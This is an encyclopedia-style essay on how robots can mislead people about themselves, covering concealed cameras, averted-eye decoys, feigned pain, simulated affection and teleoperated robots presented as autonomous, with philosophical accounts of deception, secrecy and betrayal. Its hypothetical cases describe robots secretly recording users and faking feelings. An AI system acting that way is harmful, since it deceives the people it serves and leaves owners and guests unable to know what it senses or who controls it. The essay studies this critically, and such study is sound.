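# Hidden and falsely displayed properties of robots, and when they manipulate people

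## How a robot can mislead people about itself

Robotic deception is the use of a robot's speech, movement or appearance to give people a false or misleading impression. The impression can be about the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment. It can also be about the robot's own properties: what it senses, where its recordings go, what it can do, whether it feels anything, what goals it pursues and who controls it. A robot can mislead people about these by hiding a property it has, such as a working camera, or by appearing to have one it lacks, such as the ability to feel pain.

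Philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and engineers disagree about when it is wrong for a robot to hide or falsely display its properties, and even about when doing so is deception. Some hold that a robot's show of affection tricks people into one-sided relationships. Others reply that people can respond to a friendly robot without believing anything false, and that a completely tactless robot would fit badly into human company. Fewer people defend concealed cameras than defend shows of affection.

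### Robots, cues and anthropomorphism

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), defines a robot as an embodied artificial agent, meaning a computer-programmed thing that can sense its surroundings, process what it senses and act on those surroundings. This definition includes robot vacuum cleaners. Social robots are robots designed to understand people and interact with them in a socially appropriate way. Their uses include assistance, education and companionship at home, according to Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a systematic review of experiments in human-robot interaction (HRI).

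People learn about a robot mostly from cues, which are anything in its speech, movement or appearance from which they infer something about it. Eyes suggest that it can see, and a groan suggests effort. Some cues aren't humanlike, such as a small red light that people take to mean the robot is recording.

Many of the cues by which a robot can mislead people work through anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that are not human. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) distinguishes this from humanlikeness, which is a feature of the machine, such as a face, a voice or a way of taking turns in conversation. Designers choose a robot's humanlike features, but anthropomorphism happens in the person, so designers can encourage or discourage it but not prevent it. Owners give names to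 robot vacuum cleaners that have no face. Movement alone can be enough. In an experiment by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched a film of plain geometric shapes moving about and described them as characters with motives.

Babel and colleagues list three causes that psychologists give for people's habit of treating machines as humanlike. The first is "elicited agent knowledge." People know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so that knowledge comes to mind first when an unfamiliar thing starts to act. The second is "effectance motivation," the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Guessing what a machine wants is often a quick way to predict what it will do. The third is "sociality motivation," the wish for company.

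People's social responses to machines go well beyond naming a vacuum cleaner. In the Media Equation experiments, also known as Computers Are Social Actors, people treated technology that acted like a person as a social actor. Babel and colleagues connect this finding with the care people gave their Tamagotchi toys and with owners' mourning for robot dogs. They add that the machines in the early experiments gave people little back, whereas current systems converse, speak in the first person and claim to have intentions and emotions.

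A social response is weak evidence of a false belief, though, because someone can thank a robot while knowing that it is a machine. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a scoping review, therefore separates the question of which design cues could disguise a robot's artificial nature from the question of which impressions people with dementia form. According to *Social Robots and Society*, some ethicists regard anthropomorphizing robots as a mistake that can lead to deception, while other ethicists and roboticists think it can be useful or fitting.

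People can overestimate or underestimate a robot's abilities. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) write that a robot's looks and behaviour can lead people to overestimate what it can do. But a humanlike body also suggests human limits. People expect a robot with two eyes to see what is in front of them but not, to use Danaher's example, to see in infrared. The same face can therefore lead people to overestimate a robot's capacity for feeling while underestimating its capacity for surveillance.

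### Hiding the truth and showing the false

The oldest classification used here comes from the study of deception in general. In *Cheating and Deception* (1991), Bell and Whaley drew on warfare, animal camouflage, sport and stage magic, and concluded that every deception either hides something real or shows something false. They divided each kind into three forms, which the last column illustrates with robot examples.

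| Form | How it works | An example from Bell and Whaley | What it could look like in a robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking (hiding) | The real thing blends into its background | Tanks in desert colours | A lens behind a dark panel |
| Repackaging (hiding) | The real thing looks like something else | An armed frigate disguised as a small freighter | A microphone inside a decorative button |
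| Dazzling (hiding) | People know the thing exists but cannot make it out | Movement orders to five "Third Armies", only one of them real | A settings page that buries the one active data flow among dozens of inactive ones |
| Mimicking (showing) | A copy reproduces some features of a real thing | A hunter's duck call | A recorded human sigh |
| Inventing (showing) | The deceiver makes up a new reality | A fictitious officer, built around a dead body with false papers | A life story for the robot |
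| Decoying (showing) | An alternative draws attention away | A quarterback who looks left and runs right | Eyes that turn away while another sensor records |

Esposito and colleagues applied the distinction between showing the false and hiding the truth to robots, and separated speech from nonverbal behavior. In speech, a robot shows the false by stating a falsehood and hides the truth by omitting, concealing or equivocating. Without speech, it can show the false through facial expressions, gestures, its distance from a person or the path it takes across a room. It can hide the truth by leaving out a gesture or expression that would normally have given people important information.

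### Standing norms and Danaher's definition

A cue that hides or shows something may or may not be deceptive. If a robot with a badly calibrated sensor says it sees a person who has already left, it is making an error. Philosophers usually distinguish deception from error by the deceiver's beliefs and intentions. Danaher thinks this works poorly for robots, because a robot may mislead people about whether it has beliefs and intentions. He starts instead from an account by the computer scientist Will Bridewell and the philosopher Alistair Isaac.

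The central idea of Bridewell and Isaac's *Reasoning About Deceit* is the standing norm, an expectation that governs an activity by default. The best-known norms for conversation come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should give enough information but not too much, say what is true, stay relevant and be clear. Bridewell and Isaac represent such norms as a ranked set of goals. A speaker tries to satisfy as many as possible and follows the higher-ranked goal when two conflict. For example, when Will asks whether he is a great singer and Alistair tells him he is the best, Alistair is putting politeness above strict truthfulness. Deception proper occurs when an ulterior motive, a goal from outside the set, outranks the standing norms.

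Their example is a used-car salesman who says that the wheels are in great condition. If he knows they are bad, he is lying, and if he has no idea, he is bullshitting. If they are fine but he mentions them to keep the buyer from asking about the engine, he is paltering. In all three cases he puts selling the car ahead of being truthful, even though what he says when paltering is true. Knowing whether a statement is true is therefore not enough to tell whether the speaker is deceiving someone.

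The salesman example makes the line between a standing norm and an ulterior motive look firmer than it is. Bridewell and Isaac count politeness among the standing norms, so a polite untruth can fail to qualify as deception. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) use the same framework but treat complimenting a depressed friend on a haircut as deception, though perhaps justified deception, because it breaks the norm of honesty for the sake of a "superseding norm" of supporting one's friends. The line is harder to draw for robots, because people have had little time to settle what they may expect of a machine that makes conversation.

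Danaher keeps the framework and widens it. Bridewell and Isaac wrote about speech, and much of what worries people about robots happens without any. Critics speak of dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of humanlike cues in ways that mislead people about what a machine is or does. A glance or a posture raises expectations just as a sentence does, and a robot can violate them. His definition accordingly has three conditions. Robotic deception arises when

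- a robot uses a signal, which may be a speech act or an anthropomorphic cue,
- in a way that violates the norms people usually associate with that signal, most often because it is false or misleading,
- and this serves some ulterior end that belongs either to the robot or to a third party.

A robot can meet the last condition without having a mind. Danaher notes that even a simple algorithm has an output that it "aims" to produce. He thinks the more important question is whose goals these really are. Often they will be the designer's or the manufacturer's. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him.

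### Danaher's three kinds

Danaher sorts deceptive signals by what they are about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, and his example is a medical robot that pushes unnecessary treatment. He sees little about this kind that is special to robots, since the rules that apply to a human who misleads a patient should apply to a robot too. The other two kinds concern the robot itself. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it uses a signal to conceal or obscure one that it has.

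"Superficial" here refers to the robot's outward behaviour and looks, and does not mean trivial. However, Danaher argues that most cases given this label are not deception, and he reserves his strongest charge, betrayal, for cases involving hidden states.

He insists on distinguishing between concealing a capacity and feigning one because either can occur alone. A robot with working eyes may look away while its hidden camera films, concealing one capacity without feigning another. A robot that cannot see may seem to look at someone, in which case it feigns sight but conceals no capacity.

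### Four cases

This section tests these distinctions on four cases. Danaher takes the example of the averted eyes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay on privacy and home robots that proposes "honest anthropomorphism" as a design principle. The cleaning robot and the sore co-worker come from short stories that Rosero and colleagues wrote for an experiment.

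1. A robot turns its eyes away from a person, as someone would who wanted to give them privacy. A concealed camera goes on recording.
2. A guest in a rented holiday house sees a robot housekeeper that does the daily cleaning and gives no sign of any other ability. It records video as it works, including while the guest is there, and nobody mentions the camera.
3. A robot in a home goods shop helps a fellow worker carry a large couch and says that it will be really sore tomorrow. It cannot feel anything, but the worker, concerned, tells it to stop and asks someone else to help.
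4. A company presents a robot as acting on its own. In fact a person at a distance controls it, wholly or partly.

### Why the division is not a clean one

Bell and Whaley held that all showing involves hiding, but that hiding almost never involves showing. When the robot co-worker complains of soreness, it displays a false feeling and also obscures the fact that it has no feelings. Hiding the cleaning robot's camera from the guest requires no pretence beyond the machine's ordinary appearance.

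Remote operation fits hidden state deception and superficial state deception equally well. Presenting a remotely controlled robot as autonomous hides a property it has, control by a distant person, and displays one it lacks, independence. The classification depends on which of these one names first. The averted eyes combine hiding and showing differently, because the false display is a means of hiding something. Danaher classes them as hidden state deception because of the camera, but in Bell and Whaley's scheme the turning eyes are a decoy, which is a form of showing.

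Published classifications contradict each other because the same display can both hide a truth and assert something false. Babel and colleagues say that a humanlike face shows the false, whereas a claim of agency (acting independently towards one's own goals) or selfhood (having a lasting identity and a mental life) hides the truth. Their example is a chatbot that says "I think" while it performs statistical calculations. Under Danaher's definitions, the same words would be a false display, because they suggest a state that the system lacks. Babel and colleagues focus on the fact that the words obscure, which is that the machine calculates. Danaher's definitions focus on the claim that it thinks, which Babel and colleagues consider false. Danaher's classification is more useful here. If "I think" hides the truth because it obscures the calculations, then a humanlike face also hides the truth,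 because it obscures the motors, and no case is left that only shows the false. Babel and colleagues also call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" at present, which fits their category of showing the false better than that of hiding the truth.

A more radical response is to drop the distinction. Esposito and colleagues report an objection by the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra, who argues that the two kinds of deception are inherently connected because people infer a robot's hidden states from its superficial ones. They accept this and merge both kinds into a single category, deception about the robot's state, as distinct from deception about the external world. That may be adequate for sorting experiments, but it obscures a difference in what one would have to prove. An inspector can establish that a robot contains a camera by opening it up, whereas establishing that it feels no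 pain first requires a view about what pain in a machine would be, and philosophers disagree about that.

Hiding a property and displaying a false one are easier to tell apart if we first name the property and then ask whether the robot has it. A design hides a property when the robot has it but people are kept from learning this, either by silence or by a misleading cue. A design displays a property falsely when it gives cues of one the robot lacks. One design can do both, and the remedy may then differ from case to case. Telling people about the remote operator corrects both errors, because nobody who knows of the operator will think that the robot acts alone. Removing the movable eyes from the first robot ends the false display but leaves the camera just as hidden, so the person is in the same position as the guest with the cleaning robot.

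## Hiding a property: silence, withholding and disguise

The maker of a robot, or the host who rents out a house with one in it, may say nothing about its camera, withhold that it has one from someone entitled to know, or have the robot give a misleading cue, such as turning its eyes away. Philosophers disagree about which of these acts is deception, and whether the case of the cleaning robot in the holiday house counts depends heavily on the definition.

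### Ignorance and false belief

Much of the disagreement is about whether deceiving people requires giving them a false belief. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This can be done without words, as in Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. A trick that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive, because the definition requires that someone actually form the false belief.

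Someone who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, but not mistaken like someone who thinks it is Riga. Similarly, if one person hides a section of the newspaper so that another won't learn of a harmless earthquake abroad, the second person lacks a true belief but has gained no false one. Mahon calls this "keeping someone in the dark" and does not regard it as deception.

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed a much wider account in 1977. They called it "positive deception" to add to or sustain a person's false beliefs, and "negative deception" to make a person lose a true belief or leave them without one. Either can happen by commission, when the deceiver does something, or by omission, when the deceiver lets it happen. For example, a maker who covers a lens so that nobody will notice it deceives by commission, and a host who never mentions the lens deceives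 by omission.

On these accounts, how to classify the host's silence depends on what the guest is thinking. If the guest is ignorant, having never wondered about a camera, Chisholm and Feehan would say that the host deceives the guest, and Mahon would say that the host keeps the guest in the dark. If the guest assumes that the robot only cleans, and the host notices the mistake and lets it stand, Chisholm and Feehan would call this positive deception by omission. It does not meet a stricter definition from Mahon's earlier work, which requires the deceiver to produce the misleading evidence. The host has produced none, though the maker may have, by choosing a shape that suggests the robot only cleans.

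Chisholm and Feehan count failing to add to someone's true beliefs as deception, but rank it as the least bad form. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon thinks they should not call it deception at all, and notes that Augustine and Aquinas did not. Don Fallis agrees that it is not deception but denies that this matters much morally. He argues that leaving people ignorant is as much a way of manipulating what they know, and so what they do, as giving them a false belief.

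Fallis's argument fits the holiday house well. A guest who has never thought about cameras and a guest who is sure there are none will both walk past the robot undressed. But the first guest may start to wonder and look for a lens, while the second guest's false belief gives them a reason not to look.

### Withholding what someone expects to hear

Nobody can mention everything, so an account of wrongful silence has to distinguish it from ordinary reticence. The philosopher Thomas Carson holds that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation that someone will provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of a legitimate exemption that would save her client a lot of money but doesn't mention it. Carson says she thereby causes the client to believe, falsely, that there is no way to save more. By contrast, he does not keep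 his neighbour in the dark by failing to mention that he was once a Cub Scout.

Mahon makes two objections in his review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He grants that an adviser who means her client to believe something false deceives him, but he doubts that a clear expectation proves she had that intention. She might have been lazy, for instance. He also objects that Carson puts the same act in two categories. Carson's definition of keeping someone in the dark and his condition for deception both cover people who fail to pass on information that their role requires them to give. Mahon concludes that this part of the definition describes deception.

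Mahon distinguishes reticence from secrecy by relevance. A plane passenger who doesn't mention an inoperable tumour while chatting with a stranger is reticent, because the illness is irrelevant to small talk. Not telling their children about it may be keeping a secret. Mahon's definition is that a person keeps a secret from someone in an exchange when they don't say something they believe, while believing that the other person does not believe it and that it is relevant to the purposes of the exchange.

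A host who rents out a house and knows that a robot films inside it would normally meet all of these conditions. But the definition depends only on what the host believes. A host who sincerely thinks the camera is no concern of the guest's is not keeping a secret, and neither is a host who doesn't know the robot has a camera. The maker knows about the camera but usually has no exchange with the guest. Mahon allows that people can keep secrets outside exchanges, but he defines secrecy only within them, so it remains unclear whether the maker is keeping a secret from the guest.

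Many moral philosophers hold that keeping a secret, unlike lying, is permissible unless something counts against it. But Mahon argues that secrets need a justification just as lies do, though a weaker one may be enough. Someone who keeps a secret denies another person information that they would want in that person's place, and so treats that person as less deserving. There are good reasons for the secrecy of surprise parties and anonymous peer review. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for not telling a paying guest about a camera, and most hosts would want to know about one in a house they had rented themselves.

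Privacy is a reason for the host to disclose the camera, even though it can also be a reason to keep one's motives to oneself. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a woman who asks a neighbour to build her a shelf. The neighbour was once proud of his carpentry and has felt worthless since a stroke. He assumes that she wants his help, when her real aim is to help him. Cohen considers this manipulation but not deception, because nobody clearly expects neighbours to announce such motives. He adds that a general duty to reveal one's intentions would breach people's privacy and harm their dignity. The host, however, can disclose the camera without exposing anyone's inner life, whereas staying silent exposes the guest's.

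Carson's "clear expectation" could mean that the guest predicts the host would mention a camera, or that the guest is entitled to be told about it, whatever they predict. On the first reading, companies could escape the condition by making concealed recording so common that people stop expecting to be told. Silence would then no longer count as deceiving them, and the people who most distrust robot makers would lose the protection first.

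*Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (Sætra, 2021) gives an example of how expectations can change the nature of an act. In some markets, a seller can greatly overstate a product's price without betraying the buyer, because both know that people bargain this way. The comparison supports reading Carson's condition as an entitlement in the robot case. Buyers who know the custom can protect themselves by haggling, but a guest who meets an unfamiliar machine for one weekend knows of no such custom and has no way to bargain.

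Even if the expectation is treated only as a prediction, it has several parts. A guest may guess that a cleaning robot uses a camera to avoid the furniture without guessing that it also listens, stores the pictures or sends them out of the house. Thinking that robots often have cameras is also different from thinking that hosts may keep quiet about them. A survey that asked only whether people believe a robot can see would therefore not show whether Carson's condition holds.

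### Cues that point the wrong way

When a robot turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps filming, the gesture itself is misleading evidence, like the bag in Kant's example, so there is no need to ask what the person expected to hear. Danaher calls this "undeniably deceptive" because it violates the norms that people associate with the gesture.

Gaze is an especially effective cue. Sætra points out that humans and other animals cooperate through joint attention, which depends on following one another's eyes, and that eye contact increases trust between people. A robot can imitate eye contact, a glance at an object or an averted gaze without using its "eyes" to see. Sætra thinks these behaviors may be deceptive if designers add them only to get a certain response from people.

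He also argues that deception harms people other than the person deceived, and that even a white lie reduces trust in a particular area. If someone always praises their partner's clothes, the partner can no longer rely on their opinion of an outfit. Similarly, once people learn that one robot films with its eyes averted, they can no longer rely on averted eyes to tell them that another robot has stopped looking, even when it has.

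The table applies each account to both robots.

| Account | Robot with averted eyes | Cleaning robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional definition | Deception, if someone meant the gesture to mislead and the person believes that the robot isn't watching | Not deception by the host, if the guest has simply never thought about a camera |
| Chisholm and Feehan | Deception by commission | Deception by omission, even if the guest has no belief about cameras |
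| Carson's withholding condition | Not needed, since the gesture actively misleads | Deception only if there was a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation |
| Mahon's definition of a secret | More than a secret, if the aim is a false belief | A secret, if the host thinks the camera relevant to the guest and says nothing |
| Danaher's hidden state deception | Deception | Doubtful, because the robot may give no deceptive signal |

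The averted eyes can count as deceptive under all five accounts, though the traditional definition requires proof of someone's intention. The accounts differ on the cleaning robot because under each one, whether silence is deceptive depends on something different, such as the guest's beliefs, the host's beliefs or the norms of the situation.

Danaher's definition gives the most surprising verdict, which is that the cleaning robot may not count as hidden state deception. The definition requires the robot to use a signal, and this robot may give none. Danaher includes looks among the cues that can deceive, but the robot's appearance would count as a signal only if people had settled norms about what a housekeeping robot's appearance implies about cameras, and they probably have none. A manufacturer could therefore avoid hidden state deception by building a plain box with a lens that nobody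 notices.

### Designing robots that hide less

Lawyers and roboticists have approached the same problem through privacy. Kaminski and colleagues expect home robots to cause three types of privacy problem. Data privacy problems would include a robot uploading video of the living room. Boundary management problems concern the limits people set on others' access to them, which a robot might cross by following someone into a bedroom. Social or relational problems could arise when people confide things to a robot that they would never say to a recorder.

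They propose five design principles:

- data minimization, or collecting no more than necessary,
- purpose specification, or stating what the data is for,
- use limitation, or keeping to that purpose,
- honest anthropomorphism,
- dynamic feedback and participation, which could mean showing people what the robot is sensing and letting them change it.

Honest anthropomorphism would rule out the averted eyes. It would not protect the holiday guest, because the cleaning robot has no humanlike feature that misleads. The guest needs the other principles, for example a notice in the room that the robot is recording, or a robot that doesn't store video. A notice in the owner's app would not help, since guests rarely have it. Kaminski and colleagues hope their principles will inform regulators as well as engineers, but they also recognise that regulating such a young technology has drawbacks.

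Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, build on this essay with a taxonomy of dishonest anthropomorphism. They sort the ways humanlike cues can mislead people about what a robot is doing and identify the harms each can cause. They base the taxonomy on theories of how people manage their boundaries and on philosophical work about prediction and perception.

According to Danaher's summary, Leong and Selinger worry that people react automatically to humanlike features and so are less able to protect themselves against abilities that a robot's body doesn't suggest. They therefore want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they work differently from a human.

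Pelican Crossing's *Block that metaphor* (2018), a column about an earlier draft, says the taxonomy was meant for "privacy by design," the practice of building privacy protections into a product from the start. The column contrasts this approach with Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Asimov tended to treat a robot as an independent being that might injure someone, while a household robot also brings its manufacturer into people's personal space. The harm may be more diffuse than an injury, and the manufacturer may intend it.

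Danaher criticizes Leong and Selinger for using "dishonest anthropomorphism" both for feigning a capacity and for concealing one. The distinction matters for their remedy, transparency about how a robot differs from a human, because a robot could truthfully announce that it is a machine without feelings and still say nothing about its second camera. To prevent hiding, this transparency has to include the robot's sensors and data flows.

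### Hiding as betrayal

Spying through a companion robot seems worse to many people than spying through a website, even if the company obtains the same information. To explain why, Danaher starts from Bridewell and Isaac's principle that deception may be permissible when its ulterior motive serves a greater good. He thinks a company that records people for marketing could hardly meet this standard, while a government trying to prevent a terrorist attack might. But he argues that hiding by social robots often deserves a stricter rule, because it is a form of betrayal.

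Danaher's argument draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. A market exchange is a typical thin relation, with a limited purpose and few moral duties beyond the contract. Family and friendship are typical thick relations. A sense of belonging, a shared history and shared meaning hold them together, and Margalit calls these their "glue."

1. People in a thick relation owe each other loyalty. They must protect one another's interests, and other moral considerations do not easily override this duty.
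2. Betrayal dissolves the glue by giving someone good reason to reconsider what the relation meant. Often the betrayer shows every sign of commitment while acting against the relation, typically with a third party, as in an affair.
3. Some people have thick relations with robots. Companies market certain robots as companions, friends or carers, and a robot that shares someone's daily life can help to create the glue.
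4. A robot that conceals a capacity and uses it against its user's interests, for instance by recording for its manufacturer, gives the user good reason to reconsider the relation.
5. Such a robot therefore betrays its user, which is a more serious wrong than the same deception in a thin relation.

The argument depends most on its third step. Margalit himself suggests at one point that only humans can have thick relations. Danaher answers with ethical behaviourism, his view that a robot's consistent outward behaviour is enough to justify treating its apparent states as genuine. If that is right, a robot that behaves like a friend in every respect can be one. Ironically, as he acknowledges, critics who call all robot affection fake cannot use his explanation of why hidden recording is so bad, because on their view there was never a thick relation to betray.

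Danaher's own view, ethical behaviourism, faces a related difficulty. It requires a robot's behaviour to be consistent, and he says that a robot which shows affection at some times and harms its user's interests at others may be a false friend. Secret recording is also behaviour, so if a companion robot has sent its owner's conversations to the manufacturer since the first day, the evidence as a whole suggests that it never was a friend. The owner has then discovered that there was no friendship, which is painful but different from being betrayed by a real friend. The argument works better for a robot whose maker adds the recording after years of loyal service. One could reply that an affair doesn't prove there was never a marriage, but a human spouse can have loved someone and then failed them, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a device that worked exactly as designed.

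Coggins (2025) rejects friendship with robots more directly. Some philosophers had used the sociology of everyday life, especially Erving Goffman's work, to argue that people can be friends with robots. Coggins uses the same sociology to argue against them, because friendship requires honest communication about one's biography and robots cannot meet that condition. If this is correct, even consistent behaviour cannot make a robot a friend.

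Danaher has another reason for the third step that survives these objections. He argues that a company that sells a robot as a friend shouldn't escape the duties of friendship just because the product is a robot. This argument depends on what the company has led people to expect, not on whether the robot can be a friend. But then the company is what betrays the owner. Sætra takes this position outright, regarding robots as mere vessels for human deception. He thinks deception involves betrayal whenever people trust that honesty is the norm in a relationship. On his account, an owner can be betrayed without having a thick relation with anything.

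Another objection is that people may not expect loyalty from robots. It is based on experiments by Bertram Malle, John Voiklis and their colleagues, which found that people expect robots to follow a more utilitarian morality than humans. Danaher replies that the experiments used trolley-style dilemmas, in which the robot must sacrifice one person to save several, and that we may learn little from these about a companion robot at home. He adds that what people expect of robots doesn't settle what they ought to expect.

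### Guests, bystanders and fiduciary duties

Even if people can be friends with robots, the betrayal argument hardly applies to the holiday guest, who has known the cleaning robot only for a weekend. Danaher himself counts our relations with a robot barista or an autonomous car as thin, and the guest's relation with the cleaning robot seems thin too. A bystander, who neither owns the robot nor agreed to its use, has even less of a relation to betray.

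A robot's loyalty to its owner could even make things worse for guests. Danaher expects people to want their robots to deceive outsiders on their behalf at times, as a father might cover up his son's vandalism. He is thinking of deception about the outside world, but an owner could argue in the same way that a loyal robot should be allowed to film guests secretly to protect the owner's property.

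Conflicts can also arise within a household. Suppose a daughter buys a companion robot for her elderly father and watches him through its camera. Danaher denies that manufacturers can claim the robot's loyalty, since they are outside the relation between robot and user, but he allows that a robot may owe loyalty to several users at once, so the father and the daughter may both have a claim. He compares such conflicts to those of a person with several friends, and says that in both cases one should not betray friends to outsiders or to one another. This rule seems to forbid the robot from secretly filming the father for his daughter, even though she bought it.

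A fiduciary duty might protect owners with fewer assumptions. The law requires fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, to act in the interest of their clients or beneficiaries. Danaher considers imposing such duties on robots or on the companies that control them. He has reservations because the duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relationships, and because relying on them would overlook the potential benefits of thick relations with robots.

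Neither is a strong reason to prefer the betrayal argument. Legislators can extend a legal duty to new relationships, and owners can still grow attached to their robots when the manufacturer has such a duty. A fiduciary duty also applies to a company that can change the product and pay for breaches, and it would create the professional obligation that Carson's condition requires. A manufacturer that kept quiet about a camera would then be in the same position as Carson's tax adviser, even if the owner had never thought of the robot as a friend.

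But a manufacturer's fiduciary duty to its clients would not cover their guests, just as a lawyer's duty to a client does not cover the other side in a lawsuit. A rule that protects guests has to apply to anyone within range of the sensors, as laws on concealed recording devices can. Mahon's argument about secrets offers a moral basis for such a rule, since it depends only on whether the host, in the guest's place, would want to know about the camera.

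## Showing a property the robot lacks

Robots can falsely display feelings, competence or autonomy. People can usually check competence and autonomy. A test can show whether a robot recognises faces, and a company's records can show whether someone was steering its machine. Feelings are harder to check because philosophers disagree about what a machine would need to have them.

The Furby, a talking toy robot of the late 1990s, displayed both competence and feeling. It arrived speaking only "Furbish" and used more English over time. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) describes giving Furbies to 30 children of primary school age. Most became convinced that they had taught theirs to speak English, and one five-year-old was also confident that hers loved her. An engineer could have shown the children that the English was in the toy from the start, but showing the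 five-year-old that her Furby didn't love her would have taken a philosophical argument.

Whether a robot understands is partly a question of competence and partly a question as disputed as whether it feels. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a program that answered people like a psychotherapist by matching and rearranging their own words. A short test shows that Eliza can't understand in the sense of answering questions about what someone has said, but it tells us less about whether Eliza grasps what it is like to be angry with one's mother.

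False impressions of competence can be dangerous even when nobody grows fond of the robot. In *Are social robots inherently deceptive?*, Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues (2026) discuss Guglielmo Tamburrini's warning that people may delegate too much to a robot if they think it has abilities it lacks.

### The objection to simulated care

Turkle, a sociologist who has studied people's relations with machines since the 1980s, thinks that robots press our "Darwinian buttons." A robot that makes eye contact, tracks someone's movements or gestures in greeting sets off responses that people evolved for dealing with living things. They want to look after it, and soon they imagine that it cares about them too. But the robot doesn't care about them, and Turkle holds that a relationship depends on what both sides feel. She writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love" (quoted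 in Danaher). By 2023 she was making the same complaint about companion chatbots, and said that life online had accustomed people to "the pleasures of companionship without the demands of friendship" (Harvard Gazette, 2023).

Robert and Linda Sparrow raised a similar objection to robots in elderly care in 2006. Mark Coeckelbergh's *Are emotional robots deceptive?* quotes their view that people who feel loved by a robot usually do so because they believe it has properties it lacks. The Sparrows add that failing to see the world accurately is itself a minor moral failure.

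Turkle's objection doesn't depend entirely on false beliefs. She describes a former colleague, Richard, who was left severely disabled by a car accident. Some of the aides at his rehabilitation centre had hurt him on purpose, and one had dragged him by his tubes. He granted that a robot would never do that. But he said that the person who dragged him "had a story," and that he could find out about it. Richard preferred even a cruel aide to a robot, and he had no false beliefs about either. He objected that care from a machine lacks something valuable, which could be true even if nobody were deceived.

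One of Turkle's own studies complicates the charge of deception. In 2001 she and her colleagues introduced children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, and the children treated it as a creature with needs and a sense of humour. Cog's main developer then showed each child how it worked, including the instructions scrolling on a computer screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. They may still have believed that Cog liked them, but if its behaviour engaged them without that belief, "deception" is the wrong word for its effect.

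### Danaher's ethical behaviourism

Danaher argues that most displays of feeling by robots aren't deceptive. He bases this on ethical behaviourism, a theory about when evidence justifies us in treating an inner state as genuine. The theory leaves open what inner states are.

Danaher begins with human relationships. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only judge by what he says and does. If he said he loved her but didn't act like it, she would have good reason to doubt him. He concludes that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of someone else's inner states.

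He then asks whether other evidence could override it, starting with biology. Many people would say that a whimpering dog expresses a feeling and a whimpering robot does not, because the dog is made of living tissue. Danaher replies that if the robot whimpers as consistently as the dog, and as part of an equally rich pattern of behaviour, only an "unjustifiable fealty to biology" supports treating them differently.

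Someone might say instead that genuine feeling requires a brain. If a brain has to be made of neurons, this repeats the argument from biology, but if anything that does the same job counts, a robot could have one. Danaher also mentions people who lack much of the usual brain tissue because of hydrocephalus but behave much like other adults. We don't dismiss their feelings after seeing a scan. He thinks we would find it hard to dismiss even the feelings of someone who had no brain tissue and still acted normally. He admits that such a person may be impossible, which weakens the example. We may trust the behaviour of people with hydrocephalus partly because we assume the brain tissue they do have is producing it.

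If neither biology nor brain structure overrides behaviour, a display of feeling isn't deceptive merely because a robot makes it. Danaher adds that when we are uncertain, we should err on the side of giving moral consideration to too many beings rather than too few.

This appeal to caution is a better argument about how to treat robots than about whether to allow deception. Being unsure whether a robot can suffer is a reason not to kick it, but not a reason to let its maker tell customers that it loves them. Caution on the customers' behalf would mean not letting the maker say this, since customers may spend money on something that feels nothing and love it for years.

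### Painted eyes

Ethical behaviourism allows for mistakes. Danaher says that painting a pair of eyes on a robot shouldn't convince anyone that it can see. To find out, one has to look at more of its behaviour, such as whether it can describe how a person looks, name the colours and fabrics they are wearing, or follow them around the room with its gaze.

These questions test what Danaher calls completeness, the richness of the behaviour from which we infer a capacity. He also requires consistency, meaning that the robot's behaviours fit together. A robot that performs only some of a human friend's caring acts has incomplete affection, which he regards as unsophisticated rather than false. A display is deceptive when it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour.

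Sight is unusually easy to test for because a robot that can see can do things a blind one can't, such as naming the colour of a scarf that is new to it, so painted eyes won't fool people for long. It is much harder to think of something that only a robot in real pain could do, since a designer can always add more signs of pain, such as grimaces, to a robot that feels none.

Turkle rejects all behavioural tests of feeling. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, she says that machines that make us think they listen and care have passed "the Turing test for empathy." She thinks this shows that Alan Turing, who proposed judging machine intelligence by conversation, chose the wrong kind of test, because it measures behaviour, not authenticity. Danaher would ask how she can detect authenticity in anyone except by their behaviour.

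### Musiał's objection

Musiał (2023) argues in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* that we can't tell from behaviour alone when a robot is falsely displaying an inner state. He illustrates this with three versions of a love story.

1. B behaves in every way that their culture considers loving, and lie detectors and brain scans agree, but B doesn't want to marry A. A decides that B's love isn't genuine.
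2. B marries A and afterwards behaves much less lovingly. A believes that the love is genuine.
3. B doesn't marry A, who leaves. B treats a new partner, C, just as B treated A, and doesn't want to marry C either. C believes that the love is genuine.

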